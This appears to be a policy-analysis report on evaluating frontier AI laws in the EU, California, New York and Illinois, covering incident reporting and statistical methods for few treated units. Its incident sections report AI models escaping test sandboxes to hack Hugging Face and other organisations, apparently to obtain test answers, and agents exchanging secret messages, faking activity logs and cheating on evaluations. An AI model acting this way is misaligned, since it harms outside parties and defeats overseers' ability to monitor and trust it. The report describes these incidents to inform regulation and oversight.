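# Evaluating frontier AI rules when few developers and jurisdictions exist

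## The rules, the developers and the causal question

Frontier AI rules are laws and codes for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nearly all are recent. The frontier part of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute and relies on developers to let a government institute test their models. The main purpose of these measures is to lower the risk of catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

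Whether the rules lower that risk is a causal question. For example, did SB 53 make any developer safer than it would otherwise have been? The answer depends on what SB 53 requires and which companies it covers, which is mostly public information. It also depends on what those companies would have done if California had not passed the law, and no record of that exists.

### What each regime requires

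Two thresholds settle who has to comply. One is the computing power that went into training a model, counted in operations (single steps of arithmetic): 10^25 in Europe, and ten times as many, 10^26, in the three American states. The other exists only in the states, where the heavier duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a comparison of the American and European laws. With penalties and the British arrangement added, the regimes look like this:

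| Regime | Who it covers | Main requirements | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market; the EU's AI Office can add or exempt models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
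| EU code, safety and security chapter | Developers that choose to sign | Safety framework and model reports for the AI Office, outside evaluators, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | August 2025 | None of its own; the Act's fines back the Act's duties |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, report with each release, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
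| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Similar, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
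| UK voluntary testing | Developers that agree to take part | Access for the government's AI Security Institute to test models; no legal duty | 2023 | None |

The European entries combine a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act applies to every company with a model above the threshold on the EU market, whether or not that company has signed the code. The Act's frontier duties are broad, and the code spells out how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety and security chapter; Meta declined. Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the European Commission's guidance on what this involves. The Commission expects such a company to explain how its own measures satisfy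 the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code, and warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The code therefore still serves as the benchmark for Meta's conduct, even though Meta did not sign it.

The American laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits it to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU code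 adds harmful manipulation to a similar list.

SB 53 divides its duties by company size. Any frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and not punish risk staff who raise the alarm. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a model, and tell the state about risks from models it uses in-house. If it breaks a promise in its framework, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

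Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *The new frontier* that New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and that the amendment brought a rather different bill into line with California's SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The laws still differ in that a Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, while New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules, and left out the whistleblower section.

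Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. The law follows the same core template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its most important addition is a required audit, which neither of the other states has (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

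It is uncertain how much these penalties influence developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The maximum fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act rises with turnover.

The regimes also differ in what outsiders can see. The American laws require developers to publish frameworks and release reports on their websites, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Under the EU code, developers send the full documents to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Incident reports to the three states are confidential. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by January 2029.

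### How many companies the rules reach

No government has yet published a list of the companies its frontier rules cover. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to the American and European laws, and treats Meta as bound by the EU Act. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a guide to the Illinois act by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as likely targets.

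*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a much lower count. It uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computing power goes into large models. As of May 2026, Epoch estimated that three models exceeded 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen fell between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the state laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI.

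The count of two is better read as a minimum, because Epoch's numbers are estimates and the legal test covers more than released models. SB 53 applies to a company as soon as it starts a training run of the required size, and it adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run's total. Four large developers is therefore a reasonable working figure for the states. For Europe, about eighteen models, several from the same developer, suggest at most a dozen companies. A firmer count should come in 2027, because New York and Illinois will each require large developers to file a disclosure statement and must publish the names of those that file.

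Location excludes few developers from either law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in California. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which is an easy condition for an online product to meet.

### What it means for a rule to have an effect

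Let Y stand for whatever outcome is of interest, for one developer at one time. Y(rule) is the value that Y takes if the rule applies to that developer, and Y(no rule) is the value it takes if the rule does not. The effect of the rule is the difference:

effect = Y(rule) − Y(no rule)

Y(no rule) is the counterfactual. It describes the same company in the same month, with the same models, staff and competitors, but without the rule. Looking at the company a year earlier, or at a rival in another country, may help us guess at the counterfactual, but neither is equivalent to it.

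Suppose that in March 2026 a developer subject to SB 53 gave outside testers 20 working days with a new model before its release. If the company would have given them 20 days without the law, the law had no effect. If it would have given five, the law added 15 days. If it would have given 30, but cut back because its staff were busy with legal paperwork, the law took away 10 days. The public record would show 20 days in all three cases. Nobody can observe the same company in the same month both with the law and without it, so at least one of the two numbers needed to calculate the effect is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data about the developer will not solve it, because the missing number describes what would have happened without the law.

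The effect of a rule also depends on what "no rule" means. Twenty business days is the minimum that the EU code recommends for outside evaluators. Suppose the developer had signed the code and would have allowed 20 days for that reason even without California's SB 53, but would have allowed only five if there were no frontier rules at all. Then SB 53 had no effect on testing time, but the rules together added 15 days. Someone deciding whether California should keep its law needs to know the effect of SB 53 with everything else left in place, while someone deciding whether governments should regulate frontier developers at all needs to know the combined effect.

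In most fields, researchers estimate an average effect over many units rather than the effect on a single one. With hundreds of hospitals or schools, the peculiarities of each tend to cancel out, but averaging over only four developers does much less to remove them.

### Compliance, conduct and risk

Discussions of whether a rule "works" often conflate three questions: whether developers complied, whether the rule changed what they did, and whether that change reduced risk. Each question needs different evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

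Compliance is the easiest to establish because it only requires comparing what the developer did with what the law requires, with no counterfactual. The Illinois audit makes this comparison. As METR reads the act, the auditor must check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required reports, but doesn't have to judge whether the models are safe. A clean audit will therefore be good evidence that the developer complied, but much weaker evidence of anything else.

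A developer can comply fully with a rule without changing anything it does. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers were already voluntarily writing and publishing safety frameworks, and New York's lawmakers copied this finding into the RAISE Act. Both legislatures also found that not every developer's disclosures were consistent or sufficient, so there was some room for improvement. But SB 53 also lets a developer meet its reporting duty through a system card, the technical document that many companies already issued with each new model. A well-prepared company could therefore have been largely compliant when the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

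A law can affect a company whose conduct does not change, by keeping an existing practice in place. If a developer would have stopped publishing its framework in mid-2026 under commercial pressure, but continued because SB 53 required it to, then the law had a real effect even though an observer would have seen no change. The law's effect on conduct is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the law, and a before-and-after comparison is only a rough guide to that difference.

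Some duties are more likely than others to have led developers to do something new. The quarterly summary of risks from internal use is a plausible example, because developers would have had little reason to send regular reports to a state office without being required to.

A rule can change developers' conduct without reducing risk. SB 53's penalty for breaking one's own framework gives a developer a reason to keep its promises more faithfully, which should make its models safer. But it also gives the developer a reason to promise less, or to word its promises so loosely that nobody can show a breach, which would tend to increase risk. Similarly, the quarterly summaries help only if writing them leads someone in the company to fix a problem, or if an official who reads them does something useful.

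Only the question about risk corresponds to "safer" in the question about SB 53. Anyone who tries to answer it, or the question about conduct, meets the same obstacles:

- There are few units to compare, perhaps four large developers under the state laws and no more than a dozen or so in Europe.
- Developers sell largely the same models everywhere, so a change that one government brings about will usually reach customers living under all the others.
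- The EU Act, the EU code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the first part of SB 315 all take effect within about seventeen months, a period in which the models themselves are changing fast.
- The companies helped to shape the rules: CSIS finds largely the same firms, among them Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, giving input on every framework it compared, and a bill analysis from the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53.
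- The catastrophes that the laws are meant to prevent are rare, and reports of lesser incidents go to offices that keep them confidential.

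## What can be counted when catastrophes are rare

The direct way to find out whether a rule lowers catastrophic risk would be to count catastrophes with and without it. For frontier AI, the numbers are far too small for this to work.

### A year with no catastrophe

Suppose that each of n developers has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what happens at one company has no bearing on the others. The probability that all n get through the year without one is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a quiet year would be a surprise, so a quiet year is some evidence against high values of p. By the usual convention, a value of p stays in the running as long as it gives the quiet year at least a 5% chance. The highest such value solves:

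(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, explained the rule to doctors interpreting studies in which no patient had the complication of interest.

The EU rules could cover at most about twelve developers. If all twelve went a year without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate would be 22% per developer per year. At that rate the industry would average more than two catastrophes a year, yet about one year in twenty would pass with none. The American state laws probably cover only the four large developers, and for four the bound is 53%. The true rate may be far lower, but a single year without a catastrophe is compatible with both 20% and 0.01%. Twelve developers would need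 about 25 years without a catastrophe to lower the bound to 1%.

Even this is optimistic. Developers use similar methods and can share the same weaknesses, so twelve of them provide less information than twelve independent trials. Their models also change every few months, so a year without a catastrophe in 2026 is little evidence that the models of 2028 will be safe.

### How long a comparison would take

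Evaluating a rule requires showing that the risk is lower with the rule than without it, not just that the risk is below some ceiling. Nobody knows the real risk, but suppose for illustration that a developer without the rule has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the rule halves this to 1 in 200. Let T be the number of developer-years observed with the rule and, separately, without it, where one developer-year is one company watched for one year.

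Counts of rare, independent events have a convenient property: the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, unless the expected count is very small. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the expected gap has to be 2.8 standard deviations, so:

√T × (√0.01 − √0.005) = 2.8 × 0.71

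The bracket is 0.0293, so T is about 4,600 developer-years on each side. With six developers under the rule and six outside it, the study would take more than 760 years and require about 46 catastrophes on one side and 23 on the other.

The effect of a stronger rule would be easier to detect, but the study would still have to be impractically large. Even if the rule eliminated the risk, the result would be statistically significant only after at least six catastrophes without the rule and none under it. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, a study would need nearly 800 developer-years in each group.

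### Counting incidents instead

Researchers therefore have to use proxy outcomes, which they can observe more often. The number of developer-years needed is inversely proportional to how often the event occurs. If each developer had ten incidents a year, and the incidents were independent, the method above would detect a halving with about five developer-years with the rule and five without it. But a fall in the proxy is good news only if the risk of catastrophe falls too, and researchers have to measure the proxy in the same way with and without the rule.

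Incidents are the most obvious candidate, because a model that has already attacked an outside company has shown some of what a worse event would require. The trouble lies in the measurement. The number of incidents that reach a government office is the product of three quantities:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

Reporting duties are supposed to raise the share of noticed incidents that developers report, and may also raise the share they notice if companies start to look harder. Suppose there are 40 incidents a year, and developers notice a quarter of them and report a fifth of what they notice, so the office receives two reports. A rule then cuts the incidents to 20, but developers notice half of them and report 80% of those, so the office receives eight. Anyone who looked only at the reports would see that they had quadrupled and conclude that the rule had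 backfired, even though incidents had halved.

The count can also rise for reasons unrelated to the rule. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. The count might therefore rise even if a law prevented a third of the incidents that would otherwise occur.

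### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models escaped to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

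Other cases came to light afterwards. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had flooded a public registry of Ruby software packages in May. They had also spent two months on a dormant German wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. Outside researchers found the wiki activity, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* recounts, and none of the monitoring in place had caught it. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The "share noticed" in the formula above is therefore well below 100%, and outsiders raised it by noticing two of the best-known cases.

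#### California

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm: a death or injury caused by the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a death or injury caused by the developer losing control of the model, or a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The emphasis on harm was deliberate, because an analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

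The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that it is unclear whether this category covers the breach. They think it possible that the models deceived OpenAI, though in July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They also think the exception for tests arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reads the same exception as excluding the incident. Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

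California's officials were more definite. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In late August, after he spoke, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation which found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but does not help settle the question of catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the German wiki or the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. OpenAI has since called for the law to be strengthened.

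New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. Their laws were not yet in force in July, but a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same doubts in all three states.

#### The European Union

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that it may not have had to. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines as death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits this incident, and "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects.

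Two other documents fill the gap, though neither binds a court. The Commission's guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, and the EU code, which OpenAI signed, requires a report when a model directly or indirectly led to such an incident. Whether the Act covers this breach is also uncertain, because the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and that its involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act.

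OpenAI's reporting of the other cases was uneven. It filed a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders can't check whether the report arrived "without undue delay". OpenAI did not report the Ruby incident, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The breach led to a report to the European AI Office, while California law required none. Since the company, models and security were the same in both cases, the difference shows that the European reporting duty, as the Commission reads it, is wider. It is not evidence that European rules made OpenAI's testing any safer. OpenAI also disclosed the breach publicly, so it might have told the AI Office without any legal duty to do so.

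The wider duty does not seem to have given the Commission a full count either. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected.

### What California will publish

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from members of the public. It must leave out of the annual report anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

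California's public-records law does not apply to incident reports, developers' summaries of risk from internal use, or whistleblower reports. The office or the attorney general may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not authorise them to share the internal-use summaries in this way.

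Researchers will therefore get only a total for the whole industry and won't be able to compare developers. The first total could well be zero, because the best-known breach of the year fell below the threshold. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that something did and nobody noticed, or that a company noticed and didn't report it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

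Later totals of reported incidents may not be comparable with the first. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies in September to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". If the legislature agrees, the count will probably jump in the year the new definition takes effect, even if developers behave as before.

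Public databases are no substitute, because they tend to follow the news. The incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has at least six entries that involve the Hugging Face breach, dated from 21 July to 6 September. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats it as a single event, while OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines it with incidents at Meta and Anthropic. Anyone who counted entries would count this one break-in several times because it got a lot of coverage.

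### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. The rate of catastrophes equals the rate of near misses times the chance that a near miss escalates. Suppose a developer has 20 near misses a year and one in 1,000 escalates, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2%. A rule then cuts the near misses to ten, but the models have meanwhile become more capable and one in 500 now escalates. The risk is still 2%. Nuclear and aviation regulators can use decades of accident records to estimate how often near misses escalate, but frontier AI has no such records.

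The number of near misses also depends heavily on how people classify events. KQED describes an April test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed-off system and send a message once it was out. The model did so, then found a way onto the open internet without being asked. One company might record this as a test result and another as a near miss. SB 53 does not require reports of near misses as such, and LawAI wants the Commission to clarify whether the European reporting duty includes them. A rule that did require such reports would produce new counts with no earlier ones to compare them with.

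### Evaluation results

Evaluations measure what a model can do, for example whether it can carry out a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. They are relevant to risk because a model that lacks an ability can't cause harm through it. But good safeguards may prevent a dangerous ability from causing harm, so a rule that improves them could make the world safer even while scores for dangerous abilities keep rising.

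Scores also depend on how thoroughly the developer tests. A company that removes the safeguards and works hard to draw out a model's abilities will get more alarming results than one that runs a quick check. The EU code pushes developers towards thorough testing. SB 53 may have the opposite effect for internal use. A large developer must summarise whatever assessments it conducts but may decide how thorough they are, so, as LawAI points out, it can limit what the state learns by assessing less. Models can also distort the results. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

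### Disclosures and access for testers

Disclosures are easy to count, but, like the quarterly summaries, they reduce risk only if someone acts on them or if expecting to write them makes the company more careful. A rule that requires disclosure will also increase the number of disclosures almost by definition.

A researcher also can't treat a lack of disclosed incidents as evidence of a good safety record. In July OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, and KQED cautioned that this did not mean the others had had no such incidents. By September Meta had disclosed incidents too. A safety ranking based on the number of disclosed incidents would have put the most forthcoming companies at the bottom.

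Access for outside testers is more closely connected to safety, because testers may find a fault that the developer missed while there is still time to fix it. But a rule can change the amount of access without changing how much that access helps safety. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission would ensure that it received access to Mythos if needed. More access after that date would show that the Commission had gained leverage, but not that anyone had found and fixed a fault as a result.

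The terms of outside investigators' access matter as much as the amount, but a count of investigations leaves them out. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face breach, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

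## Statistical comparisons with one or two treated units

Researchers who settle on a proxy outcome, such as the number of working days outside testers get with a new model, still need to estimate what the developer would have done without the rule. Economists usually build this estimate from units the rule does not cover, most often through difference-in-differences or synthetic control. Both methods can produce an estimate with a single treated unit, but it is much harder to determine how far that estimate might be from the truth.

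### Difference-in-differences

Take two invented developers. A rule covers developer A but not developer B, and both give outside testers more time after the rule begins:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (rule applies) | 10 days | 20 days | +10 |
| Developer B (no rule) | 8 days | 13 days | +5 |

The estimated effect is A's change minus B's change:

(20 − 10) − (13 − 8) = 5 days

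The method uses B's change to estimate how much A would have changed anyway, so A's counterfactual is 10 + 5 = 15 days. A's two-day lead at the start doesn't affect the result, because the subtraction cancels any constant gap between the companies.

What does matter is the parallel-trends assumption: without the rule, A and B would have changed by the same amount. Suppose A would have added nine days regardless, because it was about to release a much more capable model. Then the rule added only one day, but the estimate is still five. In general:

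estimate = true effect + (A's change without the rule − B's change)

Nobody can observe how A would have changed without the rule, so no data can confirm that the bracket is zero. Researchers usually check whether A and B moved together in earlier periods. This helps, but two companies that moved together in 2024 may not have done so in 2026.

The assumption also depends on the scale. If both developers would have increased testing by the same proportion instead of the same number of days, A would have reached 10 × 13/8 = 16.25 days, and the effect would fall to 3.75 days. Trends can be parallel on both scales only if the two developers start from the same level or neither changes.

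### Synthetic control

Synthetic control compares the treated unit with a weighted average of several controls, which may resemble it even if no single control does. In the method's best-known application, *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated the effect of California's Proposition 99. From January 1989, this measure raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns.

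The donor pool, meaning the states that could contribute to the average, excluded states that had introduced large tobacco programmes of their own or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more in the years after 1988, which left 38. The study weighted these states so that their average matched California before 1989 on cigarette sales and on predictors of sales, such as prices, income, beer consumption and the share of young people. No weight could be negative, and the weights had to add up to one. Most states got a weight of zero or close to it. "Synthetic California" was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut.

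Cigarette sales in California and synthetic California had stayed close since 1970, which is the main reason to believe that they would have stayed close without Proposition 99. In 1988 California sold 90.1 packs per person and synthetic California 91.6, while the plain average of the 38 states was 114.2. After 1989 sales in the two diverged. By 2000 annual sales were about 26 packs per person lower in California than in synthetic California, and the average gap from 1989 to 2000 was nearly 20 packs, or about a quarter.

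One test of whether chance could explain the gap repeats the whole procedure for each of the 38 other states, as if that state had passed Proposition 99. It then divides each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before 1988. California's ratio, about 130, was the largest of the 39. If the treated state had been chosen at random, the chance of choosing the one with the largest ratio would have been 1/39, or 2.6%.

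Abadie's *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) sets out when the method is credible. The effect has to be large compared with the outcome's ordinary swings. Some similar units must be neither subject to the rule nor affected by it. If the treated unit reacts before the official start date, the researcher has to use an earlier date in the analysis. A weighted average of the controls must be able to reproduce the treated unit, which it can't do if the treated unit is more extreme than all of them. The data must cover a long period before the rule and enough time after it for the effect to appear.

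Frontier AI rules meet few of these conditions. The American state laws apply their heavier duties to the developers with the most revenue and computing power, so no average of smaller companies can match them on either measure. The tobacco study had 19 years of data from before the tax, but xAI was founded only in 2023. Companies that helped write the rules could also easily have adjusted before the rules took effect.

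### Why ordinary standard errors fail

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. With few treated units, the usual formula can make an estimate look far more certain than it is. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, a survey of the problem, explain why with a simple comparison of averages. Let N₁ be the number of treated units and N₀ the number of controls, and let σ₁² and σ₀² be the variances of the outcome in each group. The variance of the estimated effect is:

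σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

The usual formula estimates σ₁² from how much the treated units differ from their own average. A single treated unit is its own average, so the estimate is zero and the formula leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty.

Alvarez and colleagues simulated 100 controls and a treatment with no effect. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. With one treated unit, the true variance was about 99 times the average estimate, so the standard error was about ten times too small and the test gave a false alarm 84% of the time. The rate was 35% with two treated units, 22% with three, 16% with four and 15% with five. The conditions were favourable because outcomes were normally distributed and varied equally in both groups, and the error could be worse under other conditions.

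Difference-in-differences has the same weakness because it compares the average change in two groups. Researchers often cluster their standard errors to allow for similarity between observations from the same unit, but with one treated unit this gives the same zero. Adding control units doesn't help either, because it shrinks only the second term of the variance. The weakness depends on the number of treated units, not their share of the total.

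### What the repairs assume

One treated unit isn't enough to estimate how much its outcome varies by chance, so every solution gets that information from somewhere else. Conley and Taber's 2011 paper, *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, gets it from the controls. With many controls, the estimate for one treated unit is approximately the true effect plus that unit's chance fluctuation. The fluctuation never averages out, but the controls show how large such fluctuations tend to be. Suppose there are 40 controls and the estimated effect is five days. If the changes in two of the controls differ from the average change by five days or more, the p-value is 2/40, or 5%.

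Conley and Taber's test works only if the treated unit fluctuates in the same way as the controls. A common reason it might not is that averages for small states are noisier than averages for large ones. The test therefore finds effects too often when the treated state is small and too rarely when it is large. *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) uses the controls to estimate how the noise changes with size, then rescales it to the size of the treated unit, which requires many controls. A study of frontier developers would have perhaps eight, and would have to extrapolate to treated companies larger than any of them.

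MacKinnon and Webb's 2020 paper, *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, examines tests that move the label "treated" from unit to unit, as in the tobacco study. One version compares the estimated effects directly and becomes unreliable when units differ greatly in size or noisiness. Another first divides each effect by its standard error. This usually gives fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss a real effect, and it still performs poorly when very few units are treated.

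Another group of methods compares the treated unit with its own past. If the gap between a developer and its estimated counterfactual is larger in the first quarter under the rule than in any earlier quarter, the p-value is one divided by the total number of quarters. These methods don't assume that other companies behave like the treated one, but they do assume that the gap behaved the same way throughout the period. A p-value of 5% requires 20 quarters of data. For SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the data would have to go back to the spring of 2021, well before ChatGPT existed.

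With several treated units, researchers can estimate an effect for each and calculate how often the average would be at least as large if the sign of each effect were random. With four developers, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of plus and minus signs. Reversing all the signs leaves the size of the average unchanged, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 12.5%. Getting a p-value below 5% requires at least six treated developers, which is probably more than the state laws cover.

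Alvarez and colleagues advise researchers to choose the method whose assumptions are most believable in the case at hand and to state those assumptions. If several methods seem reasonable, a cautious researcher can report the largest of their p-values, which is safe if at least one of the methods is valid.

### The floor of a permutation test

A permutation test tests the hypothesis that the rule had no effect on any unit. Under that hypothesis, the outcomes would be the same whichever units were labelled "treated". The researcher calculates the effect under the real labels, then moves the labels to every other group of the same size and recalculates it. The p-value is the share of all labellings, including the real one, that give an effect at least as large as the effect under the real labels.

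Because the real labelling always counts, the p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of labellings. With N units in total, the number of ways to choose the N₁ treated ones is:

N! / (N₁! × (N − N₁)!)

With one treated developer among twelve, there are 12 possible labellings, so the p-value is at least 1/12, or 8.3%. Even if the rule tripled testing time, the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Alvarez and colleagues note that a study with a single treated unit needs at least 20 controls for a test at that level. With three treated units among eight, there are (8 × 7 × 6)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 56 labellings, so the p-value can be as low as 1/56, or 1.8%. The real labelling still has to rank first or second to reach the 5% level, because ranking third gives a p-value of 3/56, or 5.4%.

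Group size also matters in a two-sided test. Three treated and three control units allow 20 labellings. Swapping the two groups reverses the sign of the effect but not its size, so at least two labellings always give an effect as large as the observed one, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 10%.

The table gives the lowest possible p-value for some comparisons that a study of frontier rules might make. It assumes that twelve developers are above the EU threshold and four are under the state laws. All p-values are one-sided, counting only effects in the expected direction.

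| Comparison | Treated units | All units | Labellings | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California against New York and Illinois, during 2026 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Meta, which declined the EU code's safety chapter, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which signed | 1 | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| A single developer under a special order, among twelve | 1 | 12 | 12 | 8.3% |
| Four large developers against the other eight | 4 | 12 | 495 | 0.2% |
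| California among the 50 states | 1 | 50 | 50 | 2% |
| California, New York and Illinois among the 50 states | 3 | 50 | 19,600 | 0.005% |

A low floor, as in the last three rows, makes a small p-value possible but doesn't make it informative. A permutation test treats every group of four developers as equally likely to have come under the law, but the revenue and computing thresholds meant that the law covered the largest ones. If large developers were increasing their testing faster than small ones for commercial reasons, the test could produce a tiny p-value even if the law had no effect. The eight developers used as controls are also subject to the EU Act, and the American laws may affect them too.

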